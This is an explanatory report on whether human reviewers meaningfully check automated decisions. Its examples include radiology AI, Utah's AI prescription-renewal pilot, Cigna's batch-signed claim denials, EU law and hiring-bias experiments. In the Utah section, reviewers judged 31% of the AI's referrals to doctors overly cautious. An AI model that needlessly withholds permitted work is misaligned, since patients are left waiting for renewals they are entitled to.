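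The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with signs of a stroke. An AI system correctly flagged the CT scan as abnormal, but the radiologist concluded that there was no bleeding. The patient then received the drug t-PA, which made the bleeding worse. The patient suffered irreversible brain damage and sued the radiologist. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), participants learned before reading the case that radiologists must use the care, skill and knowledge their colleagues ordinarily would. After reading it, they judged whether this radiologist had met that duty.

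The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of two versions. In the single-read version, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI result. In the double-read version, the radiologist read the scan first without AI and then with the AI result, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the preprint of the study, reports that 106 of 142 participants sided with the patient in the single-read version, and 74 of 140 in the double-read version. Chance would rarely produce so large a gap (p=0.0002).

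Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports the results of an earlier experiment by the same group. The experiment had more than 1,300 participants and used the brain-bleed case and a second case about a missed chest abnormality.

| What participants read about the missed bleed | Experiment | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 2025 | 56% |
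| The AI missed the bleed too | 2025 | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and participants knew how often its "normal" results are wrong | 2025 | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 2025 | nearly 75% |
| The AI found it, single read | 2026 | 75% |
| The AI found it, double read | 2026 | 53% |

The second reading brought the radiologist's risk back to about what it was without AI. This gives a practice a financial reason to add a reading, whether or not it finds more disease. Suppose one scan in 20,000 leads to a lawsuit of this kind, and losing it costs $1 million. Cutting the chance of losing by 22 percentage points saves about $11 per scan, so the practice gains if an extra reading costs less than that. A radiologist would have to read every scan twice, because the first reading takes place before the AI result is known.

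Bernstein and his colleagues suggest that double reading should also improve accuracy, but AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* presents this as theory. The jurors knew only that the radiologist had read the scan twice. They could not have recognised a five-second first reading, and a hospital's records might not reveal one either unless they included the time spent.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of reading twice from the effect of forming an opinion before seeing the AI's. If jurors care only about the independent opinion, a radiologist could record one quickly and get most of the legal benefit. The researchers didn't test whether a double read helps when the AI misses the problem too. The participants decided alone, online, from a short text, whereas a real jury would hear experts and discuss the case. Most malpractice claims settle before they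 reach a jury. The experiment can't predict verdicts, but it is good evidence about people's first reactions, which lawyers may take into account in a settlement.

*Radiologist burnout* cites a survey in which more than half of breast-imaging specialists said fear of a lawsuit was a source of stress. In a European survey cited in the same article, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm from AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI. If they go along with a false alarm, the patient faces the anxiety and cost of further tests, while the radiologist avoids the scenario that jurors punish most.

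### Whether radiologists catch the software's errors

That incentive comes on top of automation bias. Bernstein told AJMC that radiologists seem to be more accurate overall with AI, but that in his group's work, wrong AI results led some to misread scans they had read correctly without it. So a radiologist's signature doesn't guarantee that someone will catch the software's mistakes.

Radiologists say that AI software does not easily sway them. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who used software to detect brain bleeds. Only two trusted the software when it conflicted with their first impression, while about half trusted it when it agreed. Only 18.5% thought false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable. But people are poor judges of their own biases, and survey answers are weaker evidence than how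 radiologists actually read scans. Agreement may also be more dangerous than disagreement, because a radiologist who sees nothing at first glance may stop looking once the software reports nothing either.

The FDA does not rely on radiologists to notice when software goes wrong. Harrison.ai's petition argued that licensed radiologists would readily detect changes that made a tool less safe. The agency replied that nobody may know the true diagnosis until after the software has contributed to a wrong one. With a suspicious mammogram, for example, a doctor often needs a biopsy to find out whether the software was right. The agency's position is in some tension with device rules that leave every decision to the clinical user, though it can reasonably want both a tested tool and a doctor making the decisions.

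Radiologists also miss findings when they read scans without AI. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (2026) covered 3,902 examinations, 176 of which showed a brain bleed. The first radiologist missed at least 24 of the 176 (14%), and at least one algorithm flagged each of those 24. A second radiologist caught 16 of them but missed the other eight. The true number of misses may be higher, since the researchers did not recheck scans that everyone had called normal.

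In that study, a second person reading the scans caught two thirds of those misses. In the mock trial, the same radiologist read the scan twice, and someone who overlooks a faint bleed once may well overlook it again. Jurors rewarded this procedure even though there is less evidence for it than for a second reader. A hospital could measure the benefit of a double read by recording both opinions and counting how often the second corrects the first, and how often the AI leads the radiologist to abandon a correct opinion.

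### What keeps radiologists on each task

Accuracy was the main limit on automating the second reading of European mammograms, and AI is removing it. No licence or signature depended on the second reader. Programmes wanted two readers because one misses too many cancers, and the trials suggest that one radiologist with AI does at least as well as two without. Where a guideline still requires two radiologists, as in Germany, that requirement may now be the main limit.

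Clearly normal mammograms are harder to judge. Since Vara's certification, European device law no longer prevents software from clearing these scans alone, but many national guidelines still do. If a country changed its guidelines and its clinics stopped reading the scans the software had cleared, that would show the guidelines had been the binding constraint. If clinics kept reading them, doubts about the software or fear of liability would be the more likely explanation. In the US, the mammography rules are enough to keep a radiologist involved, however good the software becomes.

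European device law has allowed automated reading of normal chest X-rays since 2022. If a hospital still has radiologists read all of them, the reason must be national rules, its own policies, its liability or its view of the software.

The software's false alarms and misses are enough to justify having a doctor review scans for suspected brain bleeds, though that doctor might not have to be a radiologist. With AI help, emergency clinicians have matched radiologists' detection rate for critical abnormalities on head CTs, but the clinicians raised more false alarms than they did without it. Rules that require a physician's interpretation would allow a physician who isn't a radiologist to read the scans, but a hospital's own credentialing rules might not.

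The argument that radiologists remain because AI falls short is strongest for the job as a whole. The best evidence for AI comes from narrow tasks, such as looking for cancer in mammograms. A radiologist who checks a chest X-ray for pneumonia is also expected to notice a broken rib or a tumour, compare the image with last year's, and advise the treating doctor on what to do next. Manufacturers have had trouble proving even narrow claims. The FDA told Harrison.ai that over several years it had put on hold every application for one type of detection software, each time partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results.

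Report-drafting tools like First Read are the first serious attempt to automate more of the radiologist's job. If they succeed, the legal limits will matter much more than they do now, because a hospital will have a system that could write the report but a payment rule that still rewards it for having a physician interpret the scan.

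## Prescription renewals and eye screening without a doctor's signature

Two American cases show what happens after a regulator lets software make a medical decision that used to need a doctor. In 2018 the FDA authorised a system that checks people with diabetes for eye disease, with no doctor reading the images. In January 2026 Utah let a chatbot start renewing prescriptions under a temporary waiver of its licensing laws. If doctors had been involved only because their signature was required, they should have left these processes soon afterwards.

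### An eye test without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness. Treatment works best before the patient notices symptoms, so doctors recommend regular screening. Many patients miss screening because it usually requires a separate visit to an eye specialist.

IDx-DR, since renamed LumineticsCore, lets ordinary clinics do the test. A staff member photographs both eyes, and the software advises either a referral to a specialist or another test in a year. Nobody examines the patients it doesn't refer.

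The ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind the system, tested it with colleagues in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018). They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Clinic staff ran the system, while trained photographers took more detailed images for graders at a reading centre in Wisconsin. Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy. The software detected 87.2% of cases, against a target of 85%, and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without that level of disease, against a target of 82.5%.

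Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease. At those rates, the software would find 87 of them, miss 13, and refer about 84 healthy people. The specialist would sort out the false alarms, but the 13 would have to wait for their next test. The trial did not measure how many such cases an eye doctor would have missed in an ordinary examination.

The FDA authorised the system in April 2018. Its maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, accepted liability for the system's diagnostic errors and took out malpractice insurance. In 2019 the American Medical Association adopted a policy that developers of autonomous systems must accept liability for misdiagnoses. A clinic is still responsible for its own part, such as referring the patients the software flags. This arrangement is the reverse of Elish's moral crumple zone, because the loss from a misdiagnosis falls on the company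 that can improve the software.

A dedicated billing code, CPT 92229, came into use in January 2021, almost three years after the authorisation, and Medicare set a national payment rate for it a year later.

Few clinics used the code at first. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, by Wu and colleagues, found about 15,000 claims under it by mid-2023, across all manufacturers' products. That is roughly one claim for every 2,500 of the 38 million or so Americans with diabetes. The count leaves out tests that clinics did not bill under the code, and use has probably grown since.

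The slow start of automated eye screening suggests that liability alone doesn't hold automation back, since the maker had offered to bear it from the beginning. A clinic also has to buy a camera, train staff and arrange referrals, and it may not test enough patients to cover the cost. Many people with diabetes who don't get the automated test get no eye examination at all, so low use doesn't show that clinics preferred to have a doctor read the images.

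### Utah's waiver

State and federal laws let only licensed professionals prescribe, as ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) explains. In 2024, Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can adjust a state rule for one AI product for a limited, supervised period. To do so, it needs the agreement of the agency that regulates the industry, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

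Doctronic, a telehealth company with a medical chatbot, signed such an agreement in October 2025. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Doctronic's AI may authorise renewals for Utah residents for 12 months, extendable once by up to 12 more, and the state's licensing division will not treat this as unlawful practice. Federal law still applies, and anyone the AI harms keeps their legal remedies.

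Renewals under the waiver still carry a doctor's name. The waiver also protects from professional discipline any provider who relies on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber" and has no direct contact with the patient. Once doctors stop reviewing each renewal, the state would be allowing their names on prescriptions they had not checked. The protection does not cover lawsuits, so an injured patient could still try to sue a doctor who had never seen the request.

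To renew a prescription, the patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks a national pharmacy database for a more recent prescription. The patient then answers questions about what the medicine is for, whether it works, side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent changes in health. If the software finds the renewal appropriate, it can send the pharmacy a prescription for a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply. It is not allowed to start a new treatment or change an existing one.

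The original list had 192 entries. Some carry little risk, such as vitamin E and melatonin, but others are antidepressants, diabetes drugs and blood thinners. The list leaves out controlled substances, injectables and short courses of antibiotics.

The software must pass a case to a Utah-licensed doctor if it is complex, falls outside the guidelines or contains conflicting information. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can see that the renewal came from an AI system. Every month, Doctronic has to report how many requests the AI approved and refused, how often doctors agreed, and what complaints it received. It must also report any harm it learns of.

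### From full review to sampling

The agreement has three phases. For the first 250 patients, doctors review every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they review every decision afterwards. After that, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Published accounts of the phases differ. Fortune (2026) reports that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine. If the categories are the nine classes in the drug list, that makes 2,250 renewals, far more than 250 patients are likely to need at the start. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that 10% of cases are checked in the second phase, but the agreement requires all of them to be checked.

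Doctronic's best-known figure, that its AI matches doctors 99.2% of the time, comes from the company's own study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, according to its proposal to the state. The figure measures how often the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's, and the two agreed on the leading diagnosis in only 81% of visits. EMARKETER presents the 99.2% as agreement on renewals, but urgent care is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood-pressure drug.

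The pilot's own results were lower. According to Fierce Healthcare, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The others went to a second doctor, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. The AI passed the remaining 28% of requests to a doctor, and reviewers considered 31% of these referrals overly cautious.

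Out of 100 requests, the AI would approve 72. The first doctor would question six or seven of those, and about two would still look wrong after the second opinion. But the 97% figure is generous, because the second doctor saw only the disagreements and so could only raise it. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This suggests that the AI judges a file about as well as a doctor does.

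The doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so their review doesn't show that the file was complete. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, the reviewer would probably not find out either. Nobody appears to have planted errors in the files to measure how often the doctors would catch them. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

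The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's early status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, covers about the first three months. The office had heard of no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic rated the risk in the disagreements it reported as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the office judged harm to typical users unlikely because of the safeguards. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

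Doctors were still approving every renewal around August, seven months after the launch. The waiver had removed the legal obstacle before the first patient arrived, but it required Doctronic to show that its system was safe. The agreement lists what will be measured but not the results Doctronic must achieve.

### The medical board's objections

On April 20, eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical board called for the programme's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that every refill needs a clinical reassessment to adjust doses and catch side effects and new interactions, and that patients might otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians also wrote to the board, urging strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.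 EMARKETER reports that the AMA saw the lack of physician input as a real risk to patients and doctors.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a licensed physician was approving every renewal. It also reminded the board that its role was advisory and that it should deliberate in public meetings. Physician approval answers the call for an immediate suspension, but not the board's objection to the third phase, when most patients would get a renewal that no doctor had seen. The office has since set up a joint working group with the board.

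The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gave a fuller answer in its May *Policy Memorandum* (2026). Critics wanted the AI to see each patient's full medical record, which might show a recent kidney test or a new diagnosis. The office replied that ordinary renewals often happen without the full record. Doctors covering for colleagues work through queues of requests with limited attention to each, telehealth doctors renew medicines for patients they don't know, and Utah pharmacists are already allowed to dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval.

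This is a good reply to the claim that every refill gets a careful reassessment today. But the office conceded that precise national data on how closely doctors review renewals are limited, so neither side could show how much the doctor's signature had been protecting patients. It also conceded that a patient's history matters most in long-term illness, the pilot's main target, and that a pharmacist or emergency doctor can notice things in person that a chatbot cannot.

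The office decided not to require access to patients' records, partly because an estimated 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free telehealth appointment, and note the reason if they decline.

The office proposed involving doctors again for some drugs. It wanted to remove flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, from the list of eligible drugs. Patients on the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel would answer questions about bleeding before each refill, and any worrying answer would send the case to a doctor. They would also need current laboratory results, a physician visit after about 90 days and a review twice a year. The state's slides later listed one drug as removed. The memorandum says the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, which seems to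 conflict with these proposals.

### Who pays when the AI is wrong

Doctronic took out a malpractice policy that explicitly covers its AI, an early example of such insurance. According to IT Brief UK, co-founder Adam Oskowitz said of possible harm to patients, "we will take the risk". Doctronic's agreement with the state does not set a minimum level of cover.

When the state reviewed Doctronic's terms of service, however, they disclaimed any liability for malpractice and any doctor–patient relationship, and they capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A renewal costs $4, so a patient would need more than 50 in six months for the cap to exceed $200. A malpractice policy normally pays only what the insured party legally owes, so the policy would have paid little if courts had upheld these terms.

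The office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. The slides list updated terms "to clarify liability" among the pilot's improvements. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law professor, says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that the doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible, and that courts have not yet had to decide whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility.

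The FDA's position is also unsettled. Doctronic regards its AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, but some experts think the company needs the FDA's permission. Its executives would not tell ABC News whether they had asked for it. Utah cannot waive federal law, so the FDA could still intervene.

### From renewals to first prescriptions

*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Utah's programme also included pilots by the companies Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. The state had told its medical board in April that Doctronic's AI could not start new prescriptions, but Nolla's AI can start them for acne. Mello had warned in June about this kind of expansion, although acne treatment is a fairly low-risk place to begin.

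*Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (Lund, 2026) describes Nolla's pilot, in which review becomes less strict over three stages. In the first stage, two doctors independently approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second, the app prescribes directly to up to 500 patients, and a doctor reviews every case at least weekly. In the last, doctors review a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

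Legion, which also renews prescriptions, needs more than 98% agreement over its first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's first-reviewer figure of 91% would fail both Nolla's and Legion's tests, while its 97% figure would pass only Nolla's. The pilots may count agreement differently, but the choice between one reviewer and two could determine whether a system may work without prior review.

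### The order of the steps

| | IDx-DR | Doctronic in Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of performance | Trial against an independent standard, before authorisation | Company study of a different task before launch; evidence on renewals gathered during the pilot |
| Legal permission | FDA authorisation, April 2018 | One-state waiver, October 2025, for 12 months |
| Party bearing the loss | Maker, with malpractice insurance | Company, with malpractice insurance, but its terms disclaimed liability |
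| Payment | Billing code in January 2021 | $4 from the patient, from the start |
| Human check | Specialist sees only the patients flagged | Doctor still approving every renewal around August 2026 |

For IDx-DR, the evidence took longest. The company was founded in 2010, and the trial results came out in 2018. Because the evidence came first, clinics could use the system without a doctor's reading from the first day. Utah's AI prescription renewals launched with permission and insurance in place, and evidence has been the slow step. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) described the AI as "autonomous" in January, but doctors remained involved in renewals even though the state had set the licensing law aside. By the test for a binding constraint, that law was therefore not the only thing keeping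 them involved.

Doctronic has a strong financial reason to reach the third phase. If a doctor's time costs $150 an hour, a five-minute review costs $12.50, about three times the fee for a renewal. Reviewing only one renewal in ten would cut the average review cost to $1.25 per renewal.

Passing the first two phases would not rule out serious errors. If doctors found none among 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at the 95% confidence level. After 1,250 renewals with no serious errors, it could still be as high as 0.24%, or 240 per 100,000 renewals.

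Checking a sample of renewals would not reliably reveal such rare errors. If the AI handles 10,000 renewals a month and gets five dangerously wrong, a 10% sample has a 41% chance of including at least one of those errors, and a 5% sample has a 23% chance. Either way, the doctor sees the mistake after the prescription has gone out. Sampling can show over time whether the system is getting worse, but the individual patient depends on the software flagging a case it should not decide, or on a pharmacist noticing the mistake.

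## Laws that require a person to review automated decisions

Utah suspended a rule so that software could renew prescriptions, but legislatures elsewhere have been writing rules that keep a person involved when software helps to refuse someone an insurance payment, a loan or a job. The people affected do not choose the reviewer and rarely see the reviewer's work. The reviewer's employer may gain from a refusal, as a health insurer does when it denies a claim.

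### Denials signed in batches

Many American states require a health insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Cigna had its doctors sign many of these refusals through a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". ProPublica and the Capitol Forum described the system in 2023, using internal documents and interviews with former staff.

Cigna's software compared incoming claims with a list of the tests and procedures the company accepted for each diagnosis. It marked claims that didn't match for denial and sent them in batches to a company doctor, who signed each batch electronically without opening any patient's file. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50 denials.

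Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way. At an average of 1.2 seconds per claim, that comes to about 100 hours of combined work. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in that time, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average pace.

PxDx only looked up pairs of codes in a list, so it needed no advanced AI. The doctors added no medical judgement to the result, so Cigna seems to have kept them in the process only because the law required a doctor. The law therefore meets the test for a binding constraint, but it gave patients only a formal sign-off.

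A real review would have changed the outcome because of its cost. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, screened by a nurse and reviewed by a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay small claims. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list, which it expected would let it deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. Having a doctor read each file would probably have cost more than the denial saved, so patients would have been better off even if the doctors had always agreed with the software.

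Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was incorrect to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It declined to give details. It added that these reviews happen after treatment, so they don't stop anyone from getting care. But a former Cigna executive, Ron Howrigon, told ProPublica that the company had paid all these claims before it introduced the system.

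Maryland's insurance regulator said that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would struggle to comply with state law, which requires them to be objective and flexible. California's rules already called for a "thorough, fair and objective" investigation of claims. Two Cigna members sued the company in federal court there, alleging that PxDx did not meet that standard, according to The Hospitalist.

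### What California asks of the reviewer

The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), which has applied since January 2025, goes further by barring AI, algorithms and other software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may decide what is medically necessary. The California Medical Association, which represents about 50,000 physicians, sponsored the bill, according to the California State Senate.

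State law already allowed only such a professional to deny a request. SB 1120 also requires that person to review and consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history "as applicable", and the patient's individual circumstances. A doctor who never opens a file can hardly have considered these things, so PxDx, as ProPublica described it, would break the new rule.

SB 1120 sets no minimum time for a review. The only time limits are deadlines. An insurer generally has five business days to decide a request for future care, and at most 72 hours if the patient faces an imminent and serious threat. The bill also doesn't require the doctor to record which documents they read. An insurer could replace batch sign-off with a screen that shows the doctor each patient's history for a few seconds and requires a click. A regulator would then have to argue about what "considering"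 a history means.

Other states word their laws differently. Arizona requires a medical director to review each denial individually, exercise independent judgement and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. Texas bars automated systems from making an adverse determination, even in part. Maryland's law is closer to California's. None of the three appears to set a minimum review time. Federal law largely prevents states from regulating employers' health plans if the employer pays the claims itself, which leaves many workers without these protections.

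California's regulator can inspect the software, must examine compliance during its periodic on-site surveys, and can fine insurers. A wilful violation is a crime. But no published enforcement findings appear to show how long doctors now spend on denials or how often they overturn the software. An inspector could learn a lot from computer logs, as the auditors' sign-off times at BF Borgers showed.

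### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

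Because the rule covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a company might try to avoid it by having an employee click on each result. The EU's data protection authorities ruled this out in guidelines they adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, which require human oversight to be meaningful and not a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Under this reading, a PxDx denial would probably count as fully automated, despite the doctor's signature.

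A second way to avoid Article 22 is to split the work between two organisations. If a credit agency calculates a score and a lender's employee refuses the loan, each can say the other made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice closed much of this loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information to lenders. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time.

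The reasoning is practical because, if the lender alone had made a decision, the applicant could have demanded an explanation from an employee who didn't know how the score worked, but Article 22 would not have required one from SCHUFA, which did know.

The court gave no figure for how much reliance is too much. If one lender refuses 99 of every 100 applicants with a low score, and another refuses 60 of every 100 after looking at their bank statements, the first lender's score is clearly the decision and the second's probably isn't. Many arrangements fall between these two, and a lender like the first could come to resemble the second by having staff approve some low scorers more or less at random.

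### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems, including those for hiring and credit assessment, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) sets out, the overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority. The European Commission's draft guidelines add that a company cannot take a system out of the high-risk class by adding a person who cannot overturn its output.

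Article 14 also mentions automation bias by name. The overseer must be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely on the system too much. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns this requirement into a checklist for employers. It asks, for instance, whether the software offers several options instead of one prediction, and whether more than one person oversees each case. These are sensible questions, but a reviewer who is aware of automation bias can still defer to the machine. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that it is also hard to tell when a system unduly influenced a reviewer. A recruiter who agreed with a recommendation may have been swayed by it or may simply have thought it was right.

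The strictest requirement applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If each checker accepts 20% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both would accept only 4%. But a false match usually looks a lot like the right person, so both checkers may make the same mistake, and the true figure could be much closer to 20%. EU or national law can waive the requirement for a second person in policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. This exception covers some of the uses where a false match could do the most harm.

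These rules do not apply yet. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force six days earlier delayed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review, and from August 2, 2028 to AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists missing technical standards among the reasons for the delay. The standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management.

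### Green's case against relying on reviewers

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) is the most thorough criticism of these laws, though it predates most of them. It surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made solely by software, some stressed that officials keep the discretion to overrule it, and some required human involvement to be "meaningful".

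Green's first objection is that people can't do what these policies require. The evidence suggests that they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, so they accept some bad recommendations and override some good ones. Sometimes they can't see the error. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes how this could happen with Avola, a Dutch tool that helps caseworkers decide on benefits. A check against a government database fails for technical reasons, and the tool reports that the applicant is ineligible. The caseworker has the final say but accepts the result without question, so an eligible person loses the benefit.

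Green's second objection follows from the first. If people can't provide the protection, promising human oversight makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable when it should never have been used. It also lets the agency and the software's vendor shift responsibility for the harm onto the front-line official. This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, but Green is more concerned with what happens before anything goes wrong, when an agency can add a reviewer to get approval for an algorithm it could not defend on its merits.

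Green proposes moving responsibility for oversight from individual reviewers to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan. Most current laws presume that a reviewer helps, so the proposal would shift the burden of proof to the agency.

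### Experiments with reviewers

Hiring provides some of the clearest recent evidence for Green's first objection. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people in the US screened applicants for 16 occupations, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was unqualified and was included to disguise the study's purpose. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations so they could control the amount of bias.

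*People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) describes a study in which participants chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate when they had no AI or a neutral one. When the AI favoured one group, participants did too, and they followed the most biased AI's preference about 90% of the time. "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases," Wilson said. Some participants followed a biased AI even though they thought its recommendations were poor or unimportant.

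The participants had little reason to object to any one of the AI's suggestions, because the four main candidates were equally good. The bias showed only across many choices. In one of the moderate conditions, the AI preferred the white candidate about three quarters of the time. A recruiter would need to see roughly 25 such recommendations to have a good chance of telling that rate apart from 50%. A law that requires a person to review each decision can't do much about a bias that can't be seen in any single decision.

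Participants who first took an implicit association test, which measures unconscious associations between groups and ideas, were 13% more likely to select candidates who didn't fit the racial stereotype for the job. The participants were anonymous online workers with no real vacancy to fill, so professionals might behave differently.

In 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each participant chose one applicant for a small job or loan from each of 12 pairs of real applicants, and earned more if the chosen applicant did well. They decided alone, with a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or with a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans.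 The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no measurable difference, because participants gave the discriminatory AI's grades as much weight as the fair one's. When deciding alone, they had slightly favored women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The fair AI did not remove their bias about nationality.

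These professionals deferred much less than Wilson's participants. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by following either AI. They often overrode the AI, partly to suit their own preferences, but still discriminated in the direction it suggested. A high rate of overrides therefore doesn't prove that reviewers are catching the right errors. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), from the Commission's own EU Policy Lab, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination, which is awkward because Article 14 relies so heavily on it.

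Research on judges is more mixed. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews studies of judges who see a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending or missing court. In one trial, judges followed the recommendations 70% of the time, although many would presumably have made the same decision without them. Some judges did better than the algorithm and seem to have made good use of information it lacked, while others did worse. In sentencing, judges departed from the algorithm's advice in ways that correlated with longer sentences for Black defendants. Requiring human judgement can therefore improve or worsen these decisions, depending on the judge.

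Reviewers' behavior also changes with experience, which can't be measured in a single session. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier habits. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports the opposite danger from his own research. People who used tools that gave them direct answers relied on them more over time, and then became worse at spotting even obvious errors.

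The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), which reports a randomised trial at an American child-protection agency with a sample of 4,681. Teams of social workers decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. They had only minutes for each report and could not visit every family. For a random set of families, the team could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the child's risk of removal to foster care. Teams could ignore the score, but they consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions where they had it.

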